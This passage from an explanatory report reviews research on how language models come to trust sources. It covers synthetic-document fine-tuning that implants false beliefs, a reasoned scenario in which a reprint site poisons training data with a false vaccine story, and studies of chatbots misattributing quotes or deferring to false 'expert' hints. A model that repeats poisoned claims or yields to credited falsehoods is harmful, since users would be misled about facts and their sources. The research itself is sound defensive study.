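The retraining experiment on scripted news did not show whether a model learns more readily from some sources than others. Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on version A of the invented notice, under the agency's masthead, and another on version B, under the fictitious doctor's byline. Would both copies be equally likely to tell a user to wait eight weeks for a second dose?

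A model internalises a statement from its training data if it treats the statement as true when it later answers questions. Here, a model trusts a source only in the sense that it internalises statements more readily when they come from that source. Two groups of researchers reported in 2024 that models can learn this kind of trust. In 2025 a third group, using a much larger model, changed the names in the training documents and found no effect. All three groups used artificial documents, so none measured what models learn from real web pages.

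### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, created sources with no reputation. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, in two stages.

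The data for stage one included questions and answers about the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". It also included definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings that stood in for sources. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. The model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting separate documents, because no document contained both a definition and a question.

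In stage two, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. All the definitions were correct, whichever tag they had, but the model still answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference didn't come from memorising one kind better.

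Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. They found it in several other language models and a small image-recognition network.

The study also tested sources with imperfect records. When the reliable tag was correct only half the time and the unreliable tag was wrong only half the time, the model ignored both. When these rates were 95 percent, the model internalised the reliable tag's occasional wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional correct ones, even though the training data contained answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. A model could therefore accept some false statements from a source with a good record.

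The researchers also gave the model definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. It answered the direct questions better with these than with definitions from the reliable source. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on all the data at once. But the result raises the possibility that the model had mostly learned to discount the unreliable source, and that it gave a source with a good record no more weight than one with no record.

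On the direct questions, the effect disappeared when the tag came after the definition. This makes sense because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a name that follows a claim can't affect how the model processes that claim. The same applies to a credit line at the foot of a web page.

The researchers have a partial explanation for the effect. Training on a document pushes the model's weights in a direction called the gradient. After stage one, the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag had a higher cosine similarity to the gradients of the matching questions and answers, so learning that definition also moved the model towards the right answers. Nobody knows exactly why the gradients align this way.

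They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to test whether the model retrieved the tag when answering a question. With the standard word order, the classifier could not identify which tag had accompanied the definition. The tag seems to have affected how much the model learned without remaining detectable in its activations. If larger models work the same way, a model could internalise the agency's advice partly because of the agency's name and still be unable to tell a user where the advice came from.

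### Newspapers, novels and invented mastheads

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training documents contradict each other. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. A person might be born in Nanjing and study at Stanford in one version, but be born in Paris and study somewhere else in another. Each set of facts had its own style, such as that of a newspaper or a novel, and appeared in five differently worded biographies.

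After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the biographies, the researchers compared the probabilities that it gave to short statements of the competing facts. For N pairs of statements, the preference for style A over style B is the share of pairs in which the model found A's statement more probable:

$$Pr(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p(s_A^{(i)}) > p(s_B^{(i)})\right]$$

A score of 50 percent means no preference. The model favored training text in newspaper style over text in the style of novels in 63.9 percent of tests, and over social media posts in 60.7 percent. It favored correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text in 59.5 percent, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The preference for newspapers over novels was strongest for birth dates, at 80.1 percent, and without birth dates the average would be about 60 percent. Writing the test statements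 in the style of a novel hardly changed the result, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the test to the style of the training text.

These preferences concern writing style, which most laundering leaves unchanged. Version B has the same formal sentence as version A, so a model that favours formal writing would favour both equally. If anything, the agency's formal wording would make such a model more likely to trust the fictitious doctor.

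Li and colleagues suspected that models favour newspaper style because text in that style usually agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they began biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups, A and B, which always disagreed. For some people, they added biographies that named no newspaper and supported one group or the other. For the rest, the model had only the two newspapers' conflicting accounts.

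When the additional biographies supported both groups equally, the model preferred neither. When most supported group A, the model also came to prefer group A's account of the people for whom there was no other evidence. It had apparently learned from some biographies which newspapers to trust about other people. The same thing happened when the only clue to a newspaper's group was whether its volume number was above or below 1,000, a much less obvious clue than a name.

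The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the other biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine times as much. So, at least in fine-tuning, a model's preference for formal writing can change to match whatever kind of text the surrounding data support.

### Changing the names in 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply a model can come to believe something false. They usually had a language model write 40,000 varied documents that treated one false claim as true, such as that bakers cook cakes at 450°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which is 25 times the size of the Pythia model, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model often used the claim when it wrote recipes or estimated a bakery's costs, and it defended the claim when another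 model argued against it.

In an appendix, they describe testing whether the documents' apparent credibility mattered. Some versions of the documents named well-known, credible people and institutions, some named believable invented ones, and some had no names or affiliations. All three kinds produced the same level of belief.

A fourth version, which replaced technical language with plain language, did lower belief on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between detailed true and false accounts, which were highly technical. Slocum and colleagues warn that the edit changed more than the vocabulary and often made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. The result is still consistent with the preference for formal writing.

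Explicit warnings also did little. The researchers put a sentence at the top of every document to say that it was synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false", and in some versions they also listed the false parts. The warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised the warning, so it could evidently judge a source when asked and still learn from it.

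It did matter whether the documents agreed with one another and whether they stated the false claim directly. Greater variety also helped the model apply the claim in situations the documents hadn't covered. If pretraining works the same way, an issuer that wants models to repeat its claims would gain more from many differently worded articles than from a respected byline. Version B's doctor would not strengthen a model's belief in the eight-week delay, though the missing masthead could still keep users from learning who advised the delay.

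### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that only the two earlier experiments gave the models a reason to compare sources. Each invented newspaper contradicted another, and the text tagged as unreliable contradicted the questions and answers. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents all agreed with one another. Many of their false claims contradicted what the model had learned earlier, but nothing in the new data contradicted them, so the model had no conflicting sources to compare there.

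The number of documents may also have hidden the effect of a famous name. False beliefs usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With 40,000, models may have believed the more plausible claims so strongly that a famous name made little difference. Repeating the test of names with 2,000 documents would show whether this is the reason, and would be closer to the case of an official statement with a few hundred copies.

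The earlier experiments also used much more consistent labels. Each tag was the same string in the same place in many documents, and in the main experiment it perfectly predicted whether the definition was right. The names Slocum and colleagues used were scattered through varied documents, and none had a track record that the model could learn during fine-tuning. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests that consistency matters. It fine-tuned models on documents about many false facts, and each document began with a tag that contained the fact. The models then accepted false facts placed in the tag in a prompt, and did so more often when they had been trained on more facts. The tag stated a claim rather than a source, so this is only an analogy, but the models did learn to rely on a marker that always matched the text after it.

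The same point may explain why the warnings failed. The unreliable tag became a sign of falsehood because other documents kept contradicting the definitions it marked, whereas the warnings only stated that a document was false. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the tags with "is" and "isn't" and skipped the first stage. Even this plain negation was a weak signal. The model internalised the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when asked for a name, but not when asked for other facts about the person.

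Model size is a poor explanation, because a model with 70 billion parameters should have been more sensitive to sources than smaller models. Implicit meta-learning first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew stronger in larger models, and the preference for newspaper style over social media also increased with size.

Models also have information about sources' reputations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text associate news outlets with levels of credibility that correlate with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, though it covers only eight outlets. The models could have learned these associations from articles about the outlets, without comparing the outlets' reporting with other sources. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that labels can also affect how a model uses documents in a prompt. Neither result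 shows that models take reputation into account while learning.

It is unclear what would happen in pretraining, because all three teams fine-tuned existing models. Pretraining offers far more evidence about each large website, but the evidence is scattered. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models often don't see several documents on the same subject together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that their effect weakened as they put more examples into each training step, and almost vanished when a single step covered nearly the whole dataset. Pretraining steps are very large, though none covers that much of the dataset. However, all of the model's performance got worse in this test, so the weaker effect may have had little to do with trust.

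Taken together, the experiments suggest that a source's name can affect which claims a model treats as true if the name appears consistently, comes before the claim, and belongs to a source that other documents repeatedly confirm or contradict. In most other cases, how many documents there are and how well they agree probably matter much more.

### Could reprinting earn a site trust?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data" could poison a model, and give conspiracy theories as an example. Official text is prevalent too, and this suggests a way in which laundering could pay off later. The following argument is an inference from the experiments, and none of them tested it:

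1. Models internalise a source's statements more readily if its other statements agree with the rest of the training data.
2. A laundering site mostly reprints official text, which agrees with the rest of the training data.
3. The site's name, or some other constant mark, is part of the text that the model trains on.
4. Trust that a site earns on one subject carries over to its claims about others.

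If all four premises hold, the health-tips site could reprint accurate notices for a year and then publish a false story about a vaccine, which models would internalise more readily than the same story from an unreliable site.

The premise about agreement has good support from artificial data, as long as sources conflict. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which measured how many facts a model can store, also gives it some support. The models were trained on invented biographies. Only an eighth of the text was useful, and each fact in it appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk, describing people from such a large pool that hardly anyone appeared more than once. The junk reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of two when every useful document began with a special token.

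The models learned from the data alone that the token marked text worth learning. But the junk text was not false, and the useful text counted as useful only because its facts recurred. A site full of widely copied notices would therefore count as useful, whether or not its other pages were true.

Whether official text agrees with other data depends on the issuer and the language. Health advice often agrees, because newspapers report it and clinics repeat it. Deduplication removes many exact copies but leaves reworded reports, which resemble the additional biographies in Li and colleagues' experiment. A Russian defence ministry's account of the war would contradict most Finnish text about it, so a model might trust a Finnish site less if the site reprinted the account. Russian text would contradict it less. The argument therefore works best for uncontroversial statements and in languages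 where the issuer's own text already dominates, although a government whose text dominates has the least need to disguise it.

The premise about the site's name is the weakest in ordinary pretraining. Extraction software often drops bylines, and web addresses usually stay outside the text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) write in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers "systematically" discard information such as a document's source and author during preprocessing. Some names survive in the body of an article, but a name in the last paragraph would probably have little effect.

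A model might instead recognise a source by its style. *Beyond URLs* gave small models newspaper articles by 13 *Guardian* writers and trained classifiers on the models' internal states after at most 100 tokens. Classifiers that used the later layers identified the right writer every time, but the writers may also differ in their usual subjects, so the classifiers may not have relied on style alone. A reposting site has no such style, because its sentences come from many issuers. If a model's trust depended on style, it would trust text that sounds like a ministry. A network of sites that rewrites everything with the same language model would have a more uniform style, but that style might be hard to distinguish from that of thousands of unrelated sites that use the same software.

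There is hardly any evidence that trust carries over from one subject to another. The tags preceded text about famous people in both stages, and the invented newspapers printed only biographies. A model might reasonably learn that a site is reliable about vaccination dates without trusting it on the war in Ukraine.

Even if all four premises hold, the benefit might be smaller than it seems. On one test, the model learned at least as well from a tag it had never seen as from the reliable one. If that result applies to websites, a site with a year of accurate reprints would be no better off than a newly registered one. Reprinting would only prevent the site from acquiring a bad record. This could still help a site such as DCWeekly.org, which hid about a dozen invented stories among articles taken from other outlets. If it published a few hundred articles, well over 95 percent would have been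 based on real reporting.

A fairly small experiment could test this. A researcher would invent three sites, giving one a history of accurate reprints, another a history of false claims, and the third no history. They would train a small model on pages from all three, with the site's name at the top of each page. The same new false claims would then appear under each name. Repeating the test without the names would show how much the names affect the results.

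### Putting the address back

Source metadata is an obvious remedy for text that has lost its origin. Putting a web address in front of each document would also supply the premise that the laundering argument most clearly lacks.

Gao and colleagues add domain names to training documents, then use plain documents for the last 10 percent of training, because users don't put a web address at the start of their questions. They call this method metadata conditioning then cooldown (MeCo). A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests that didn't include them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without addresses.

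With the plain stage included, the average rose to 56.7. A standard model of the same size, 1.6 billion parameters, needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score instead of 160 billion. The method also helped models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and it worked on three web corpora.

Gao and colleagues then replaced the domain names with other labels to find out why they helped:

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
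|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A different random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| Topic chosen by a language model | 56.6 |

Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smallest differences aren't meaningful. But the random codes worked as well as the real names. A model seems to benefit from labels that show which documents belong together, even without a recognisable name such as "wikipedia". This would amount to trust only if the model learns which groups are worth more attention. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may, but also that it may simply organise the material better without learning anything about quality.

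The model does attach some meaning to the names, however. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before commonsense questions, the model got 60.9 percent right, compared with 53.6 percent for the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved its answers. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its output much less toxic.

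That last result slightly weakens the hope that addresses will expose impostors. A model that responds to a plausible address it has never seen might also treat "bildd", the Russian network's misspelling of *Bild*, partly as if it were the real newspaper. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested lookalike domains, but an address is made of tokens like any other text.

### When metadata helps and when it hurts

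Fan and colleagues found a narrower benefit. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement. They suggest that different data, models or tests may explain this. Their own method mixed documents with and without full web addresses throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the model matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. This improvement appeared when the prompt contained five solved examples. With no examples, the average score was 46.9, against 46.7 for standard training.

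In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols generated from 32 artificial grammars. For some models, they labelled half of the training strings with the grammar that had produced them. The models then had to complete new strings without a label. Given only five symbols, the model trained without labels completed 81 percent of strings grammatically, and the model trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 symbols, both completed more than 80 percent grammatically, and a model trained with partial labels did best.

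The labels seem to have made it unnecessary for the model to learn to recognise a grammar from its first few symbols. Given a longer string, the model could identify the grammar and use what it had learned. People often ask chatbots very short questions, and this kind of training did worst on short inputs. But real language is much less strict than an artificial grammar, and Fan and colleagues saw little change on short prompts.

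It is also unclear which metadata are worth adding. Fan and colleagues found that web addresses helped, while quality scores rounded to a whole number and broad topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* found that quality scores on a scale at least ten times finer sped up training about as much as addresses did, and that using both gave no extra benefit in the end. The scores came from FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which ignores the publisher, so much of the speedup may have nothing to do with where a text came from.

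News is a better test of provenance, because correct answers can depend on where an outlet is based. *MAPLE* (2026) tested whether metadata helps models answer questions that have different answers in different places. On news text, keeping the metadata during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying it only when the model answered. Its researchers think most of the benefit came from the web address, since it can reveal the country, region and outlet. Corpus builders discard this information when they reduce documents to plain text.

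These studies measured how well models answer questions or complete text. None reports whether a model trained with addresses would favor a ministry's claims over a spam site's when the two disagree. Adding addresses to Li and colleagues' conflicting biographies during pretraining would be a natural next experiment, though much more expensive than theirs.

### A correct address for the wrong issuer

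Putting an address before a document lets a model take the source into account as it learns. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues took a different approach, which they called source-aware training. According to *Beyond URLs*, they added document identifiers in a short stage after pretraining so that the model could cite the documents behind its answers. Gao and colleagues note that the identifiers came after the text. The model therefore has to predict the identifier from the text.

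This is the most direct remedy for a chatbot that repeats the agency's advice without naming the agency. *The SMeL Test* describes this and similar efforts as small proofs of concept, whose models lack the later training that modern chatbots receive. It predicts that more capable models trained this way will judge sources better.

Both methods would handle version B badly, because an accurate label for it would name the health-tips site, not the agency. If the model learned to trust publishers of good vaccination advice, it would learn from version B to trust the site and its fictitious doctor. Deduplication could make this worse by keeping version B and deleting version A, along with the agency's address.

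A corpus builder could reduce the problem by recording the address of every page in a group of duplicates, instead of only the page that survived. Version B would then carry the agency's address as well as the health-tips site's, and a rule could put government domains first. The deduplication software has already found the group, so this would require little more than extra storage. It would not help with version C, which is not in the group. It could also do harm if version D, which is in the group, were the surviving copy, because the agency's address would then appear at the top of a page that tells patients to come back after two weeks.

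## What models get wrong about who said what

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long someone over 60 should wait for a second dose, and it gives the invented agency's figure of eight weeks. The number is right, but the chatbot can still get the attribution wrong in four ways:

- It names the wrong speaker, for example by crediting version B's fictitious doctor.
- It names no speaker and tells the user that adults over 60 should wait eight weeks.
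- It names the republisher as the source, in this case the health-tips site.
- It gives the advice the wrong authority, for example by calling the delay a legal requirement or one columnist's opinion.

Some of these errors are worse than others. Leaving out the speaker does no harm when the question is about the boiling point of water. A chatbot that cites the health-tips site may be right about where it found the advice, but a patient deciding whether to postpone an appointment ought to know who recommends it. A chatbot can also name the agency correctly but overstate the advice's authority by changing "advises" to "requires".

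Researchers have measured the first three failures, mostly with famous quotations and news articles. They have also tested how much a source's name affects whether a model accepts a claim, which is related to the fourth failure but not the same.

### Naming the author of a quotation

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built AttriBench, the largest recent test, from an older collection of 500,000 quotations. They kept quotations of 5 to 30 words and at most ten per author. They then matched authors of different races and genders by fame, which they estimated from the number of Google results for each name. This produced two sets, one with 7,964 quotations by 2,968 Black and White men and women, and another with 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

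The researchers asked 11 models to identify each author. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author about 25 to 27 percent of the time on the first set and 21 to 23 percent on the second. At least six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 10 percent on both, and the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B, scored below 2 percent.

On the first set, GPT-5.1 named the right author in 26.7 percent of its answers and nobody in about 13 percent. In the other 60 percent or so, it named the wrong person, which is much worse for a user than getting no name.

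These scores reflect quick recall. Berman and colleagues switched off reasoning (the working-out that many models can do before they answer) in all but one model, which only let them set it to the minimum. With reasoning, a model might rule out some wrong names or decline to answer more often. Many of the quotations are also obscure. In a sample of 3,188, the typical quotation appeared with its author's name on only about 30 to 36 pages that Google could find. All the models did better with more famous authors.

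Quotation websites are known for misattributing quotes, so the answer key could be wrong too. Berman and colleagues checked 200 quotations by hand and found two false attributions. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent, which is still far too low to explain the models' scores.

The answer key is fairly accurate, partly because the researchers discarded any quotation that the original collection listed under more than one author. This made the test fairer, but it also removed the quotations that would best show whether models repeat the web's misattributions.

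TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, came closer to testing this. Its 817 questions concern common misconceptions, and one small category covers misquotations. Larger models generally did worse overall, and the benchmark's creators suggested that this was because larger models were better at imitating falsehoods common in their training text. A model that learned from false bylines would fail in the same way. But the benchmark has been public for five years, so current models have probably trained on its questions and answers, and a good score today would show little.

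Neither benchmark tests official statements. AttriBench's cleaning rules removed authors whose names contained words such as "Ministry", "Council" or "Committee", because the researchers wanted only individual people. The agency's 21-word sentence would have been short enough, but the rules would have excluded the agency. There seems to be no comparable test for institutions.

It is hard to guess how well models would do on a test of attributing official statements. A ministry's name often appears in its own sentences, which would help, but few people collect and share quotations from vaccination notices. The test would need a more detailed answer key than AttriBench's, which gives each quotation one author. For a minister's speech, a useful key would separate the minister who issued it from the aide who drafted it.

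### Leaving the author out

Berman and colleagues also gave the models each quotation and asked them to "briefly summarize the context" in which it was written. This prompt invites a model to name the author but doesn't require it. On the first set, GPT-5.1 named nobody in about 58 percent of its answers, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in about 34 percent.

The researchers call this "suppression", which suggests that the model could name the author but doesn't. In many cases it may have been unable to, since GPT-5.1 usually couldn't name the right author even when asked. But it did leave out some names it could have given, because its share of correct names fell from 26.7 percent with the direct question to 13.0 percent with the indirect one. Kimi K2.5 fell only from 22.5 to 16.4 percent, so it credited more authors correctly in its summaries than GPT-5.1 did, even though it could identify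 fewer. How often a model credits people therefore depends partly on how it tends to answer.

To rule out ignorance as the cause, the researchers ran a second version of the test in which the prompt listed five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question. The models were almost always right when asked for the author. When asked for the context, GLM-5 failed to give the right name less than 2 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 failed about 17 percent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick's failure rate ranged from 15 percent for White men to 26 percent for Black women. These figures include both wrong and missing names.

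Models leave out the source of news even more often. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research group, asked four models about 2,267 Canadian news events with web search turned off. For events that their training data covered, 74 percent of the answers showed at least partial knowledge, and 92 percent of those named no source. The audit was about credit for journalism, so it doesn't show how often the answers also left out the ministry or company behind a story.

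### Which copy a search finds

The best-known tests of AI citations examine retrieval rather than training, so a wrong citation in them shows what the search found and how the chatbot used it.

In November 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT's new search feature 200 quotations from news articles and asked for their sources. ChatGPT gave partly or entirely wrong answers for 153 of them. One quotation came from a *New York Times* article about an endangered whale. The newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawlers, and according to the Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), ChatGPT instead cited DMS Retail, a site that had copied the whole article without permission or credit. This is the closest known case to version B.

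The Tow Center extended the test to eight search tools in February 2025. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address from an excerpt, for a total of 1,600 queries. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article in its first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3.

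Copies account for only some of these errors. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of ten excerpts, and the free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy for one, although the company had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, whose publisher blocks ChatGPT's crawler. But copies don't explain why 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages. The centre also ran each query only once, and chatbots often answer the same query differently the second time.

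Linking to a syndicated copy is a fairly mild error if the copy names the original publisher, because the reader can find the source in one more step. But the DMS Retail page had nothing to lead a reader back to the *Times*.

The Tow Center doesn't seem to have repeated the test in 2026, but others have run related ones. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* gives the best chatbots' accuracy as 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 95.0 percent for Grok 4, although accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise.

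Grok's 94 percent error rate in the Tow Center's test and its 95 percent accuracy in Suzgun and colleagues' test a year later aren't comparable. The Tow Center asked for an article's exact address, while Suzgun and colleagues asked for facts, which a chatbot can get right from a copy of the article. Search tools may now report events accurately but still cite the wrong page.

A September 2026 audit by NewsGuard suggests that the problem with sources persists. It examined 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about American elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The chatbots named the publications accurately, but this didn't help readers much because they still didn't know which political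 network was behind each one. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits commercially from such findings.

Even with a search feature, a chatbot's answer may come entirely from training. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the answer that it had not happened. Two days later, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Anyone studying misattribution therefore has to turn search off or record when the chatbot used it, because an error from a web page could otherwise look like one from the corpus.

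### How much a source's name counts

When a chatbot has several pages in its prompt and they disagree, the names on them can affect which one it believes. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented facts from invented sources, so that nothing a model had learned in training could settle the question. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers compared the probability of answer A with and without source labels:

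$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Suppose one table lists a delay of eight weeks and another lists two weeks, and a model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5 when the tables have no source labels. If attributing the first table to a government agency and the second to a social media user raises the probability of "eight weeks" to 0.7, the source preference is 0.2.

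Overall, the 13 open models favoured governments as sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Every model also favoured a table with any source over one marked as having none. Larger circulations and follower counts helped a source, but academic titles made only a slight difference.

When the prompt contained the social media user's table twice and the government's once, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favoured the user's version. The preference shifted by about 30 percentage points on average, although the second table came from the same user and added no information. Two tables from two different users had a similar effect. But when the researchers listed both users above a single table, the models still favoured the government's version. Repeating the text evidently affected the models' preference much more than the number of users behind it.

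This helps explain a result that at first seems to contradict it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with a one-sentence hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the hinted one. The models switched 41.1 percent of the time when the hint was "A subject expert chose option X", but only 12.5 percent when it said that most people had chosen that option. The majority was only asserted in one sentence, just as the two users were only listed above one table, and the prompt didn't repeat the claim itself.

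Models varied widely around the average. Gemma 4 followed the false expert 66 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 17 percent. Ravikiran and Vohra disabled reasoning where they could. They didn't report how often a model switched to the same wrong answer after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest rates in the study may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 41 percent.

Newer models still change their answers much more often when a prompt credits a false claim to an expert, a reference work or another apparently credible source than when the user simply states it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

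They also found that caution can lead models to ignore correct information. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78 percent. With a source described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also ignored more good information. Instructions to resist the user lowered both rates as well. Training a model to distrust bylines could therefore make it less willing to accept an agency's real advice.

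### Real names and imitations

Models also respond to the reputations of real outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,855 events. For each event, models chose one of three articles, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The researchers then swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles. Many of the choices moved with the names, and models chose an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source hardly helped.

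The models usually recognised an outlet by its web address or social media handle if this resembled the outlet's name, but could fail to when it didn't. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given its full name, but in only 53 percent when given its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit the models' reliance on similar names, though the researchers didn't test lookalike addresses such as "bildd".

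A model can recognise a bad source and still repeat what it says. *The SMeL Test* gave models source-labelled documents, including fan fiction and rambling texts by unknown authors, and told them to disregard anything untrustworthy. When a bad document was the only one that answered the question, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 repeated its answer at least 99 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the source.

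The models did much better when the prompt also contained a reliable document that contradicted the bad one. Reasoning models were then usually wrong less than 10 percent of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Pro once wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then described a government grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at following such reasoning in their answers.

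### Borrowing authority and dropping it

For version B, these results suggest that the fictitious doctor's name helps only a little. In the tests, a private individual ranked below a government, and a title added almost nothing. If a chatbot retrieved both A and B and they disagreed, it would probably follow the agency. The doctor's name matters more if the search finds only version B, because a model that repeats fan fiction when it has nothing better will surely repeat sound medical advice from a doctor.

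Version C drops the agency's name but may gain more authority than it loses, because "Experts advise" closely resembles the sentence about a subject expert that changed 41 percent of correct answers. A paraphrase with no attribution would be weaker, since Schuster and colleagues' models favoured text with a source. Nobody seems to have compared an anonymous "experts" with a named public agency. The experiment would be easy, and it would be useful because news stories so often replace an institution with "experts" or "officials".

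A model could also repeat a widely copied error instead of the agency's own text. Suppose a search returns the agency's page and three reposts of version D, which all wrongly give the delay as two weeks. The repetition results suggest that many models would favour two weeks, even though all three reposts descend from one error. Removing duplicates from the search results would help, but the software would also need a way to choose which copy to keep.

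Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 percent and kept most of the model's preference for better sources. The tables were much tidier than web pages, so the method might work less well in practice.

None of these studies tested models on how binding a statement is. A model could correctly choose the agency's eight-week delay over a blogger's two-week one and still wrongly tell the user that the law requires it. Testing this would need official statements with known legal force, such as the binding and advisory recommendations of Britain's vaccination committee.

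### Whether laundered text causes the errors

Models misattribute text, and the web contains misattributed text, so it is tempting to assume that one causes the other. Each of the four failures has at least one other plausible cause:

| Failure | How laundered text could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | The model learned a false byline | It never learned the author, or recalls the name poorly, and guessed |
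| No speaker | The copies in the corpus had no name on them | The user didn't ask, or later training favoured short answers without sources |
| Republisher as source | The search found only a copy | The search ranked the copy above the original |
| Wrong authority | The copies credited "experts" instead of the agency | Later training taught the model to sound confident |

Rarity and weak recall probably explain most of the errors in attributing quotations. Many of AttriBench's quotations seldom appear online with their authors' names, accuracy rises with the author's fame, and the cleaning removed the disputed quotations. A model that can't recall the author can still guess from the style and subject. Berman and colleagues suggest that models may attribute a quotation to a particular author because it is the kind of thing that author would have said.

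But rarity can't explain everything. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first set, although the researchers had matched the groups by fame. In the sample they checked, quotations by all four groups appeared with their authors' names about equally often. Google's counts are only a rough guide to a training corpus, but they contain no evidence that false or missing bylines caused this gap.

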